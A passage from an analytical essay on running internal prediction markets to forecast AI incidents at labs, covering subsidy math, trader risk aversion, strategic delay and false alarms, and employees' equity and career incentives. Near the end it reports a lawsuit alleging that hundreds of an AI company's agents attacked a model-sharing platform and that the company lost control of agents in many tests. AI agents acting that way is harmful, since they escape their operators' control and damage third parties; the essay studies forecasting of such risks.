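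Suppose this person believes the incident has probability q and owns x Yes shares. He will be x dollars richer if it happens than if it doesn't, so he values an extra dollar less in that case, by a factor of exp(−x/t). His risk-adjusted probability, the price at which he no longer wants to buy or sell, is his belief reweighted by this factor. In log-odds it is

log-odds of q − x/t.

He keeps buying until this equals the log-odds of the price p, at which point he holds

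x = t × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p).

Pennock and Wellman (1997) derive the same demand in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*. If a trader thinks the price is too high, his demand is negative, meaning that he buys No shares.

The LMSR's price has the same form. When traders have bought X more Yes shares than No shares, the log-odds of the price equal the opening log-odds plus X/b. The market maker sold those shares, so it will be X dollars poorer if the incident happens than if it doesn't. A person in that position who believed the opening probability and had a risk tolerance of b would have exactly this risk-adjusted probability. Chen and Pennock proved the equivalence in general. An LMSR behaves like a trader with exponential utility who always believes the opening probability and accepts any small trade at a price that leaves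 him no better or worse off.

Trading stops when every employee's risk-adjusted probability equals the price. The shares they hold must add up to the shares the market maker has sold, so the sum of t × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p) over all employees equals b × (log-odds of p − opening log-odds). Rearranging gives

final log-odds = [b × opening log-odds + sum of (each person's t × log-odds of that person's belief)] / [b + sum of everyone's t].

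An average of logarithms corresponds to a geometric mean, so the final odds are a weighted geometric mean of the opening odds and the employees' odds. Yu and colleagues proved that repeated trading reaches these odds for any number of outcomes and any trading order, as long as everyone keeps returning to trade. They assumed that traders consider only the current trade and don't change their beliefs when the price moves.

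### Ten people who agree

It follows from the same two equations that a trader with no shares moves the log-odds of the price a fraction t/(b + t) of the way to the log-odds of his own belief. Abernethy and colleagues obtained this result for a wider family of markets. Suppose Ana believes the probability is 1% and the price is 0.1%. If her risk tolerance is $500 and b is $10,000, the fraction is 1/21, so she spends $1.16 and moves the price only to 0.11%.

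The next table applies the formulas to ten employees who all believe 1% and each have a risk tolerance of $500.

| b | Loss bound | After one person trades | After all ten trade once | When nobody wants to trade | Weight of the opening 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $3,454 | 0.32% | 1.00% | 0.81% | 9% |
| $5,000 | $34,539 | 0.12% | 0.41% | 0.32% | 50% |
| $10,000 | $69,078 | 0.11% | 0.24% | 0.22% | 67% |
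| $50,000 | $345,388 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 91% |

Everyone in this example agrees and nobody is hiding anything, yet a hundredfold increase in b reduces the settled number from 0.81% to 0.12%, which is barely different from the probability at which the lab opened the market. The more a lab spends on the subsidy, the closer the settled number stays to that opening probability.

Each employee ends up with more shares when the subsidy is larger, 1,051 when b is $50,000 compared with 105 when b is $500. But with the larger b, it takes a hundred times as many shares to move the log-odds by the same amount.

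With the smallest b, the price reaches 1% after everyone has traded once and then falls back. Ana, who went first, bought 578 shares while they were cheap. At 1%, she thinks the shares are worth no more than their price, so she sells to avoid the risk. Abernethy and colleagues show that a returning trader acts exactly like a newcomer who has no shares and thinks an incident is less likely. (Savings that would shrink after an incident would distort an employee's trades in a similar way, starting with the first.) The fall from 1% to 0.81% comes entirely from people reducing their bets, though it could look like reassuring news.

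The formula also applies to risk-averse people who have learned from one another. Suppose the ten employees began with different evidence, shared it all and agreed on 1%. The market with b = $10,000 would still settle at 0.22%. They would know that the price understated their common belief, but none would want to hold enough shares to correct it. The traders in Ostrovsky's model would correct it because they are risk-neutral.

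### Is the model of risk plausible for such small stakes?

The ten employees in the market with b = $50,000 spend $11.69 between them, or $1.17 each. According to the model, they stop there because further winnings are worth much less to them, not because they fear losing a dollar. To someone with a risk tolerance of $500 who already stands to win $1,051 if an incident occurs, another dollar in that event is worth about 12 cents.

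Some employees would surely go further, as people do when they buy lottery tickets. With b = $10,000, one person who ignored risk and spent $20 could raise the price from 0.1% to 0.30%, above the 0.22% that ten careful colleagues would leave it at. Raising the price of a rare event costs so little that the number may depend heavily on which employees like long-shot bets.

The formula leaves out Ben's problem with deposits, which affects downward moves. If the ten all believed 0.01%, the formula would give a settled price of 0.046%, but each would have to tie up about $767 to win 54 cents. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that b dampens good and bad news equally.

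### Whose beliefs count for most?

Pennock and Wellman studied the same kind of traders without a market maker, so their formula has no b. The price in their market is a logarithmic opinion pool, with weights proportional to risk tolerance. Statisticians had long used such pools with weights meant to reflect expertise, but they had no agreed way to choose the weights. A market sets them by how much people are willing to stake. That has some appeal if confident people are usually better informed, but a wealthy executive may stake more simply because he can afford to.

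Without a market maker, the price always lies between the lowest and highest beliefs, so if everyone believes 1%, the price is 1%. With the LMSR, the price is only guaranteed to stay in that range if the opening probability counts as one of the beliefs, so it can differ from 1% even when every trader believes 1%. Pennock and Wellman also show that a group of such traders acts like one person whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs. The ten employees therefore act like one person with a risk tolerance of $5,000 betting against the market maker's $10,000.

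The subsidy can therefore be expressed as a number of people. With b = $5,000, the ten settle at 0.32%. If an executive with a risk tolerance of $5,000 joins and believes the opening probability of 0.1%, he sells as the price rises, and it settles at 0.22%. Raising b to $10,000 without him would have the same effect. Each increase in b adds weight to the opening probability, as another trader who believed it would, but a trader might later change his estimate.

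These results are unusually simple because, under exponential utility, a trader's appetite for risk does not depend on wealth. Yu and colleagues also examined traders whose appetite for risk grows in proportion to their wealth. In one example with two traders and three outcomes, the price of the first outcome settled at 44.5% or 48.0%, depending on who traded first. They proved that the order stops mattering as the number of traders grows without limit, provided that traders arrive at random and their wealth and beliefs are independent draws from one population. A market among a few dozen colleagues may be too small to make the effect of order negligible.

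### Can anyone read a price as a probability?

Economists have argued over a similar question about ordinary prediction markets, which have no subsidy. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that researchers called prices "market probabilities" without justifying the term. He analysed a large crowd of risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets, who each spend their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of one cent, a dollar buys 100 Yes contracts but only about one No contract. Every Yes contract needs a matching No, so $99 must back No for each $1 that backs Yes. A price of 1% therefore means that people who believe the probability is above 1% hold 1% of the money. Very little can be inferred from it about how far above or below the price anyone's belief lies.

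If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the average belief p̄ behind a price p can be anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 1%, for example, the average belief could be as low as 0.01% or as high as 1.99%. Manski observed that this range is narrow when the price is close to 0 or 1, so extreme prices reveal a good deal about the average. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio is more important for a lab, and at a price of 1% the highest possible average is about 200 times the lowest.

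Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that this was a worst case. They showed that if traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, the price exactly equals the average belief, with richer traders counting for more. In their simulations of other attitudes to risk, when beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, prices were typically within one point of the average belief, although risk-neutral traders produced larger gaps.

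Their field data support the same conclusion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared market prices with 1.4 million forecasts from a contest on American football games, in which players were scored by a quadratic rule. Prices were close to the average forecast but somewhat further from 50%, as expected if traders strongly dislike risk. But these events had substantial probabilities. An error of one percentage point is trivial for a football team with a 33% chance of winning, but it would turn an incident probability of 0.1% into 1.1%. They also warn that prices near $0 or $1 may be less reliable, especially when beliefs vary widely.

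How much less reliable the pooled number is depends on who disagrees. Suppose nine-tenths of the staff put the probability of an incident at 0.1%, and the remaining tenth, who have seen something alarming, put it at 20%. Suppose also that everyone has the same wealth and attitude to risk, and that nobody changes their estimate after seeing the price. The models give very different prices from these beliefs.

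| Traders | Price |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with fixed budgets | 10% |
| Logarithmic utility | 2.1% |
| Exponential utility | 0.17% |
| Exponential utility, ten people with a risk tolerance of $500, trading on an LMSR with b = $10,000 | 0.12% |

The highest price is more than eighty times the lowest. For a lab, the last two rows are the worrying ones, because a geometric mean gives little weight to a small minority who think a disaster is fairly likely. The alarmed employee could be right and still barely affect the pooled number, so it matters a lot whether his colleagues learn from his trade or only bet against it.

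### Less bias or faster settling

The formula for the settled price might suggest making b as small as possible. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, explain what that would cost. They assume exponential utility and fixed beliefs, and they split the gap between the true probability and the current price into three parts:

true probability − current price = sampling error + market-maker bias + convergence error.

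Sampling error is the gap between the truth and the price traders would settle on among themselves, with no market maker. It arises because a limited number of traders hold imperfect beliefs, and the subsidy has no effect on it. If the traders' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of traders N grows, so halving it takes four times as many traders. But staff who have all read the same flawed evaluation share a mistake, and adding more of them would not reduce it. Dudík and colleagues leave such correlated beliefs out of their analysis.

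Market-maker bias is the gap between the price that traders would reach on their own and the price at which they settle with the market maker. Dudík and colleagues show that it is roughly proportional to b when b is small. In the incident example, the bias on the log-odds scale is exactly b/(b + sum of risk tolerances) of the distance from the employees' average belief back to the opening probability. It is zero if the opening probability equals that average belief. If the staff are too alarmed and the opening rests on good evidence, the bias brings the price closer to the truth by offsetting some of the sampling error.

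Convergence error is the gap between the price when someone reads it and the price at which trading would settle. Dudík and colleagues find that each trade multiplies this gap by a roughly constant factor, equal to 1 minus an amount proportional to b, so the market settles more slowly when b is small. With a small b, each trade moves the price a long way but transfers few shares. People who disagree need to build up large opposing bets before they no longer want to trade, and until then each trader pulls the price back towards their own view.

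In a market where everyone trades once, a small b gives the last trader too much influence. With b = $500, that trader determines half of the final log-odds, so if nine colleagues who believe 1% are followed by one who believes 0.1%, the last trade alone lowers the price from 1% to 0.32%. A large b gives too much influence to whoever chose the opening probability. With b = $50,000, the last trader would determine only 1% of the final log-odds, but the price would barely move from where it opened.

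Dudík and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulation with ten traders and five possible outcomes. One outcome had a true probability of 92% and the others 2% each. Errors in the traders' beliefs often changed the relative odds of two outcomes more than a hundredfold. Averaged over twenty random orders of trading, a larger b gave a smaller combined bias and convergence error when the market ran for a short time. After many trades, a smaller b did better, and the combined error approached zero. The approximation for the bias stayed fairly accurate even at moderate values of b. However, the simulated traders kept returning to trade, whereas an employee may look at a question about a rare incident twice a year.

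Dudík and colleagues advise setting b in proportion to the sum of the traders' risk tolerances, which keeps the bias constant. For the ten employees, limiting the opening probability to a tenth of the weight would require b = $556. A risk-neutral Ana could then expect to earn about $8 for correcting the probability from 0.1% to 1%, compared with $141 when b is $10,000. The lab can't set b high enough to pay people well for their evidence and also low enough to keep its own opening estimate out of the result, unless its traders are close to risk-neutral or very numerous.

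### What a reader needs beside the number

A reader who sees only "0.22%" cannot tell whether the staff are calm or the subsidy is large. With b and the opening probability as well, the reader can at least calculate the net number of Yes shares that traders have bought, which is b times the change in log-odds. Here it is 7,705. How strong a signal this is depends on how many people bought the shares and how willing they were to take risks.

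If the reader knows the total risk tolerance T, he can undo the market maker's influence:

average log-odds of the staff = final log-odds + (b/T) × (final log-odds − opening log-odds).

With T = $5,000, a price of 0.22% converts back to the 1% that the employees believe. But the result is sensitive to T: a reader who wrongly assumes $10,000 gets 0.47%, and one who assumes $2,500 gets 4.5%. The reader can't infer T from the trading records, because an employee who holds 770 shares at this price may believe 1% and have a risk tolerance of $500, or believe 0.47% and have a risk tolerance of $1,000.

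Records of who traded and how much are still valuable because they show disagreement that the price doesn't. If five of the ten employees believed 0.1% and the other five believed 10%, the market would again settle at 0.22%, but the first five would each hold about 390 No shares and the others about 1,960 Yes shares. If all ten had agreed, each would hold 770 Yes shares. A manager who saw the split would want to know what the second group had found.

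The records also help with comparisons over time. If ninety more employees with the same belief and risk tolerance joined the market, the settled price would rise from 0.22% to 0.68% without any new evidence or change in belief. A lab that published a monthly chart of the price without the number of participants could mistake an increase in participation for an increase in risk.

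## Do traders with nothing else at stake reveal what they know?

Suppose Ana and Ben care only about their winnings from the market, are indifferent to risk and can cover any deposit. Each also understands what the other's trades imply. Even then, they may not put what they know into the price straight away.

Under a proper scoring rule, someone who trades only once does best by moving the price to what they believe. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) shows that the same is true of any trader's last trade, because the trader has no later profit to protect. The guarantee also covers myopic traders, who treat every trade as their last. It does not cover a trader who plans to come back, because her first trade affects what others do, and so the price at which she makes her second.

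### Waiting and crying wolf

Suppose Ana tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, and Ben checks whether a safeguard is broken. The two results are independent, and each has a one in twenty chance of being bad. The probability of an incident is 19% if both results are bad and about 0.053% otherwise, which averages to the market's opening price of 0.1%. If traders learned that one result was bad but didn't know the other, the price would rise to 1%.

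Ana trades first, then Ben, then Ana again, and then the market closes. Here b = $10,000, and Ana's expected profit depends on how she uses her first turn.

| Ana's first turn | If she found the capability | If she found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trade honestly | $141 | $1.36 |
| Do nothing | $198 | $3.98 |
| Pretend to have the opposite result, and Ben believes her | $141 | $25.16 |

If Ana has found the capability and trades honestly, she raises the price to 1%. Ben can then raise it to 19% if the safeguard is broken, and he makes the larger profit. If she waits instead, Ben has to trade on his own evidence. The chance that he has found a broken safeguard and raises the price to 1% is one in twenty. Ana then knows both facts and can expect to make $3,969 by raising the price to 19%. Waiting therefore earns her $198 on average, about 40% more than trading honestly at once.

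If Ana waits, the lab gets its warning later but doesn't pay any more money. Before either Ana or Ben knows their results, the lab expects to pay $22.03 in total whether Ana trades honestly or waits. If she trades honestly, she expects $8.33 of it and Ben expects $13.71. If she waits, the shares are reversed.

The largest gain from lying comes from a false alarm. Suppose Ana has found nothing but raises the price to 1% anyway. If Ben has found a broken safeguard, he takes her trade as evidence of the capability and raises the price to 19%. Ana then profits, mostly at his expense, by lowering it to 0.053%. This requires a deposit of about $35,900. If she instead just sold back the shares she had bought for $90.50, her expected profit would be about $15, still eleven times what she would expect to earn by trading honestly.

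Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* gives a more extreme example, in which the first trader misleads the second into driving the price to the exact opposite of the truth. Such tricks depend on the victim's trust. If Ben knew how often Ana raised false alarms, he would discount her trades. Chen and colleagues prove that when the two traders' results are independent and the market opens at the right prior probability, Ana cannot reduce the expected profit of a Ben who knows her strategy below what he would earn if she skipped the first turn. Since the most the two can expect to earn together is fixed, Ana's best plan is to wait until Ben has traded.

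### When does it pay to be first?

In game theory, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own. Chen and colleagues found that whether immediate honesty is an equilibrium under the LMSR depends on how the traders' evidence is related.

Honesty is the only equilibrium if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. That is, once you know whether the event happens, you can learn nothing more about one person's evidence from another's. For example, suppose a batch of products is made from either good or bad materials. Whether one customer's product breaks helps predict whether the next customer's will, but only because it is evidence about the materials.

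The proof uses a formula for Ben's expected profit. It equals b times the uncertainty about his evidence that remains after Ana's trade, minus b times the uncertainty that would remain if the outcome were known. Ana can't change the second amount, but she can reduce the first by trading honestly, because her evidence makes his more predictable. This lowers Ben's expected profit and leaves more of the total for her.

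Immediate honesty is no longer an equilibrium if the pieces of evidence are independent before anyone knows the outcome, as Ana's and Ben's were. Chen and colleagues give the example of voters who each know their own vote. One vote gives no information about another, but together the votes decide the election. If trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals everything within a finite number of trades.

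Much of the evidence about a future AI incident is more like votes than broken products, because it concerns possible causes of the incident. One team may discover a dangerous capability while another independently discovers a broken safeguard. Two tests for the same flaw may fit neither description, since their results can remain related even after the outcome is known.

Chen and Waggoner (2017) make a more general distinction in *Informational Substitutes*. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a glance at the clouds are substitutes, while temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close.

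They prove that traders reveal substitutes as soon as they can and hold back complements for as long as they can. With complements, each person wants to trade after the others have had their last chance. The theorems require that different evidence always leads to a different probability, so that traders can infer the evidence from the price. Ana and Ben's case doesn't quite meet this condition, because without the capability, the state of the safeguard doesn't affect the probability. But *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for independent evidence under the logarithmic rule, assuming that traders may hide what they know but not lie about it.

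### How strong is the incentive?

For a lab, the clearest substitutes are the results of two teams that ran the same test. If Ana waits, Ben will take the whole $141 and leave her nothing. The incentive to hurry is much weaker if the tests are different. Suppose that each test independently raises an alarm half the time when an incident is coming and about 5% of the time when one isn't. One alarm raises the probability of an incident from 0.1% to 1%, and two raise it to about 9%. After seeing an alarm, Ana expects $141 from trading at once and $139 from waiting. She should still hurry, as the theorem implies, but an extra $2 probably wouldn't persuade her to.

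The payment rule matters too. The next table compares what Ana, who already has bad news, can expect from waiting under the logarithmic and quadratic rules at the same b. Trading at once would earn her $141 under the logarithmic rule and $1.62 under the quadratic one.

| Ben's evidence | Waiting, logarithmic rule | Waiting, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same test result | $0 | $0 |
| A different test, independent given the outcome | $139 | $7.79 |
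| Whether the safeguard is broken | $198 | $32.40 |

Waiting for the safeguard check pays twenty times as much as trading at once under the quadratic rule, compared with 1.4 times under the logarithmic rule. Even the two different tests become complements under the quadratic rule, because it pays so little for moving the estimate from 0.1% to 1% that a trader does better to let someone else do it. A lab that wants early warnings therefore has another reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

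However, choosing a different scoring rule can't always solve the problem. Chen and Waggoner show that for some sets of evidence, no rule makes the pieces substitutes. They also show that only part of one person's evidence may be a substitute for another's. If Ana and Ben have both seen the same alarming test, and each also knows one of the two facts about the capability and the safeguard, Ana has a reason to reveal the shared result quickly and hold back the rest. Treating each person's evidence as a single unit could make the two look like substitutes, even though Ana would gain by revealing only part of hers.

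### Does the price get there in the end?

Ostrovsky's theorem guarantees that the price of a separable contract eventually reaches the right value. A contract is separable if its price can't get stuck at a wrong value where nobody's evidence would move it. The theorem holds in every equilibrium, including those with bluffing and delay, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any opening price. Delay still matters because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the price will be right by the time someone needs it.

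The argument starts with an outsider who knows every trader's strategy but sees only the trades. She can't expect her beliefs to drift in either direction, so they must eventually settle. If they settle while she still can't tell what the contract is worth, separability guarantees that some trader could expect to earn at least some fixed amount by correcting the price, however late it is. He would be passing up that profit again and again, which contradicts the assumption that he maximises his winnings.

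A contract is separable if it is worth more under exactly one combination of the traders' signals, or if its value rises with the sum of those signals. Ana and Ben's question is of the first kind, because the risk is high only if both have bad news. They may delay revealing what they know, but the price will eventually reflect both facts.

A result that holds only eventually is of limited use to a lab, though. Ostrovsky's traders take an infinite number of turns before a fixed closing time, whereas ten employees who each log in once a month would make 120 trades in a year. We can't tell from his theorem how close the price would be by then. He also left open whether an equilibrium always exists in the ordinary market scoring rule. Galanis and Mikhalishchev add that a small change in what traders privately know can make a separable contract non-separable.

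Traders may also reveal less when they are unsure of the probabilities themselves. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied traders who have imprecise beliefs and are ambiguity averse, meaning they dislike bets with unknown odds. The researchers found, in theory and in an experiment, that separable contracts can fail to reveal what these traders know, and that the opening price can affect how much is revealed. Suppose Ana can say only that the risk is between 0.05% and 2%, and judges every bet by the least favourable figure in that range. She will buy Yes shares only if their price is below 0.05%, and No shares only if the Yes price is above 2%. If the lab opens the market at 0.1%, she won't trade, and if it opens at 5%, she will lower the price to 2%. Such vague beliefs seem likely when the event has never happened before.

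Risk-averse traders can still reveal what they know. Chen and Pennock describe a result by Iyer, Johari and Moallemi for such traders when their evidence is independent given the outcome. In a market maker like the LMSR, they reveal that evidence in the long run, at least when nobody randomises their trades. The price is guaranteed to match the probability implied by their combined evidence only if at least one trader is risk-neutral.

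### Closing times, turns and the size of b

A fixed closing time makes the delay worse because everyone knows when their last chance to trade will come. If a question about this year's incidents closes on 31 December, people with complementary evidence have a reason to withhold it until late December, when it is nearly useless as a warning.

The lab could instead close the market at a random time. If Ben reads nothing into Ana's silence, she will prefer to trade at once when the chance of the market closing before her second turn exceeds 29%. A 23% chance is enough to make her false alarm less profitable than trading honestly. But if Ana could trade once a month, a 29% chance of closing between turns would leave the market with less than a 2% chance of staying open for a year.

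Lowering b over time has much the same effect without closing the market, because a risk-neutral trader treats a 10% chance of losing a payment like a 10% cut in it. Chen and colleagues propose such a discounted LMSR for independent evidence. They prove that the KL divergence between the price and the full-information probability shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the discount and on how complementary the evidence is. Their model assumes that everyone has all their evidence at the start, but in a lab it arrives throughout the year. If Ben reported something in November, a falling b would reduce his payment by the same amount whether he had just discovered it or had hidden it since January.

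Another remedy is to give each person a single turn, so that nobody can profit by bluffing or by waiting for a second trade. In the example, one turn each is enough, because Ben sees Ana raise the price to 1% and then raises it to 19%. The lab would have to assign the order, since people prefer to go second if their evidence is independent and first if it is independent given the outcome. The lab would also lose anything Ana learned after her turn.

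Some experimental evidence supports fixing the order in which people trade. In Jain and Sami's laboratory markets, summarised by Chen and Pennock, prices reflected traders' information better when the experimenters set the order than when traders chose when to trade. With a fixed order, traders manipulated prices more when their evidence was independent than when it was independent given the outcome, as the theory predicts. This difference disappeared when traders chose their own timing.

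Raising b does not discourage delay, since traders who ignore risk have the same best strategies at any b. With b = $100,000, Ana would expect $1,407 from trading at once and $1,984 from waiting. A larger subsidy could even encourage her to wait if returning to the market is a nuisance. She might not bother to come back for the extra $58 she would expect from waiting when b is $10,000, but she probably would for $578 when b is $100,000.

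### Paying for evidence instead of probabilities

These problems arise because traders reveal their evidence only through the price. Conitzer approaches them through mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested people have reason to tell the truth. In his schemes, people report their evidence directly and at the same time, so nobody can wait to see what others do. The sponsor then calculates the probability from these reports and a prior that everyone shares, which lets it use evidence that is informative only in combination.

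One scheme puts the reports in a fixed order and pays each person for how much their evidence improves the score, as a market scoring rule would. It costs the same in total as a market that ends at the same probability. Another scheme averages these payments over every possible order, so nobody gains or loses from their place in it. In both schemes, people who know only their own evidence do best by reporting it honestly, provided everyone else does too.

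A third version, the pivotal mechanism, pays Ana the difference between the score with everyone's evidence and the score without hers. Her best strategy is then to report honestly even if she already knows what the others have found, again provided that they report it honestly. But the payments no longer cancel in the same way. In the example with the capability and the safeguard, the sponsor would expect to pay $27.42 instead of $22.03, because Ana and Ben would each receive the reward for going last. If they had run the same test, neither would receive anything, because each report would add nothing to the other, so a second team would have no financial reason to confirm the first team's findings.

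Conitzer considers these schemes impractical if taken literally, because the sponsor would need a list of every possible report and a prior over all of them. He suggests a more realistic design that divides participants into people who have evidence and people who are good at turning evidence into probabilities. Ana would write down what her test found, and forecasters would then trade on a market scoring rule. She would earn money according to how much their new estimate improved on the old one, and the forecasters would earn money for their own corrections.

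This would suit a lab in which the person who understands a test result struggles to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. Ben also wouldn't have to guess what Ana saw. However, Conitzer doesn't analyse how people would behave under the combined design. Ana's pay would depend on the forecasters' skill, and she would earn nothing for reporting her finding if they failed to see why it mattered.

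## Do staff who share one employer's incentives still reveal what they know?

So far, Ana and Ben have cared only about their winnings. Real employees of an AI developer often also own shares in it, which can be worth far more than anything the prediction market would pay them. Ana expects to make $141 by correctly raising the probability of an incident from 0.1% to 1%. *Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026) put the stock held by Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each, when the company went public in November 2026.

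Company stock gives an employee a stake in both the incident itself and the market's estimate of its probability, and these stakes push the market price in opposite directions. An incident would hurt the company, so he has a reason to insure himself by buying Yes shares, which raises the price. A high probability could delay a release or alarm investors even if no incident happens, so he also has a reason to keep the price down.

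### Yes shares as insurance

To calculate a trader's risk-adjusted probability, Chen and Pennock multiply his probability for each outcome by the value he places on an extra dollar in that outcome, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Suppose an employee believes 1%, has logarithmic utility and would lose half his wealth in an incident. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to him if the incident happens, so his price is

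(0.01 × 2) / (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1) = 1.98%.

He will pay almost two cents for a share that he thinks has a one in a hundred chance of paying a dollar. Homeowners do the same when they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

The distortion depends on how much of his wealth is at risk. If half his money is in company shares and an incident would halve the share price, he loses a quarter of his wealth and his price is 1.33%. Someone who puts the probability at only 0.1% but would lose nine-tenths of his wealth has a price of 0.99%. A manager could not tell him apart from a colleague who owns no shares and puts the probability at 1%. She could correct for the distortion if she knew what each trader owned outside the company, but few employees would want to tell her.

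Employees who have sold their shares need less insurance. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, counted at least eight sales of OpenAI shares in five years, which had brought employees more than $9 billion by June 2026. OpenAI then bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The money was unevenly spread. In an October 2025 sale, about 75 of some 600 sellers reached the individual limit of $30 million and the rest averaged about $8.3 million, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026).

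Anthropic's staff have had less time to diversify. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the remaining restrictions expire in stages over the following year. Many employees will therefore still depend on the share price throughout the year an incident question would cover.

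The market could insure only a tiny part of such a fortune. With b = $10,000, raising the price from 0.1% to 1.98% takes 30,048 Yes shares and costs $190. If an incident wiped out $22 million of a $44 million fortune, those shares would replace about 0.14% of the loss. The trade would still be worth as much to the fortune's owner as a guaranteed $405, nearly three times its value to a colleague who has the same belief but no stake in the event.

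Wealth on this scale also changes how far people move the price. Under logarithmic utility, a person's risk tolerance equals his wealth, so someone with $44 million would move the price almost exactly to 1.98%. Ten colleagues with risk tolerances of $500 each, who all believed the probability was 1%, would have stopped at 0.22%. With the wealthy trader, the opening probability would have little influence on the pooled number, but that number would overstate what he believes.

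### What would it cost to keep the number down?

If Ana knows the true probability is 1% but leaves the price at 0.1%, she gives up an expected $141. If she knew it was 50% and left the price at 5%, also a tenfold understatement, she would give up an expected $8,304. Moving the price from the true probability to those prices would cost her the same expected amounts, as the next table shows.

| Distortion, with b = $10,000 | Expected cost | Result if no incident happens | Result if it does |
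|---|---|---|---|
| True 1% lowered to 0.1% | $141 | +$90.50 | −$23,026 |
| True 50% lowered to 5% | $8,304 | +$6,419 | −$23,026 |
| True 0.1% raised to 1% | $67 | −$90.50 | +$23,026 |
| True 1% raised to 10% | $713 | −$953 | +$23,026 |

If the true probability of an incident is 1%, a trader who lowers the market's estimate from 1% to 0.1% will make money 99 times out of 100. If he did this on one independent question a year for ten years, he would have a 90% chance of never losing, and his record would then look like a good forecaster's. An employee who keeps quiet doesn't even need a deposit, and the trading records won't show that she withheld anything.

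Ana expects to earn $141 by reporting the truth. An employee with $44 million in shares would lose that much if the share price fell by 0.00032%, which is less than three hundredths of a cent at Anthropic's offer price of $83. A 1% fall would cost the same employee $440,000, or about 3,100 times as much.

The average overstates what most employees own. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, including 600 with more than $100 million. The typical holding may therefore be closer to $10 million than to $44 million. Even for an employee with $10 million, a fall of about a tenth of a cent in the share price would cancel Ana's $141. On their second day of trading, the shares fell from $97.17 to $88.30, which cost the average employee about $4.9 million on paper.

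Even a very small chance that an internal forecast will lower the share price can outweigh the market's reward. Investors might never see the forecast, and managers might ignore it. But suppose that raising the pooled number to 1% adds one chance in a thousand of a delay that would reduce the share price by 5%. The average holder's expected loss is then $2,200, almost sixteen times what Ana would earn.

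Giving the shares away may not remove this stake. Fore notes that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to donate 80% of their equity. A donor has less need to insure that money for himself, but he may care just as much about how much he can give.

### Careers and lawsuits

An employee without shares could still worry that a pessimistic trade would hurt his career. If losing his job would cost him $1 million, a 1-in-7,100 chance of losing it because of the trade would cancel the $141.

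A dispute at OpenAI shows why staff might worry. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had all worked on safety and alignment, wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information and denied punishing them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter gives one side of the dispute and doesn't establish how many colleagues were afraid. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, staff who are unsure what they are allowed to share may keep quiet.

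Staff and managers may also fear that a recorded forecast will later be used to prove that the company expected harm. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before it. The state also quotes a warning by current and former employees that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

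These are allegations, and the employees' warning did not come from a market. But if dated market prices showed that staff had raised the probability of an incident before it happened, the state would probably quote them. The suit also highlights gaps between what a company knows and what it publishes. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A company whose staff's pooled estimate was 1% while its public reports called the risk "very low" would have a similar gap.

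The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. An employee would feel such losses mainly through his shares. His own trades could also make him a witness, because they would show what he believed and when. A lab's lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because if the number rose and the lab did nothing, it could be in a worse legal position than if it had never run the market.

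### Staff who want a higher number

Some employees would welcome an estimate high enough to slow their company down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and may not be typical, but they describe people who might gladly spend money to get a warning noticed.

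In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement requests the option to slow down, and signing it does not mean that someone would distort a forecast. The signatures are also weak evidence that staff feel free to speak, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed too. Giving an internal risk estimate higher than the one managers have published could feel much riskier.

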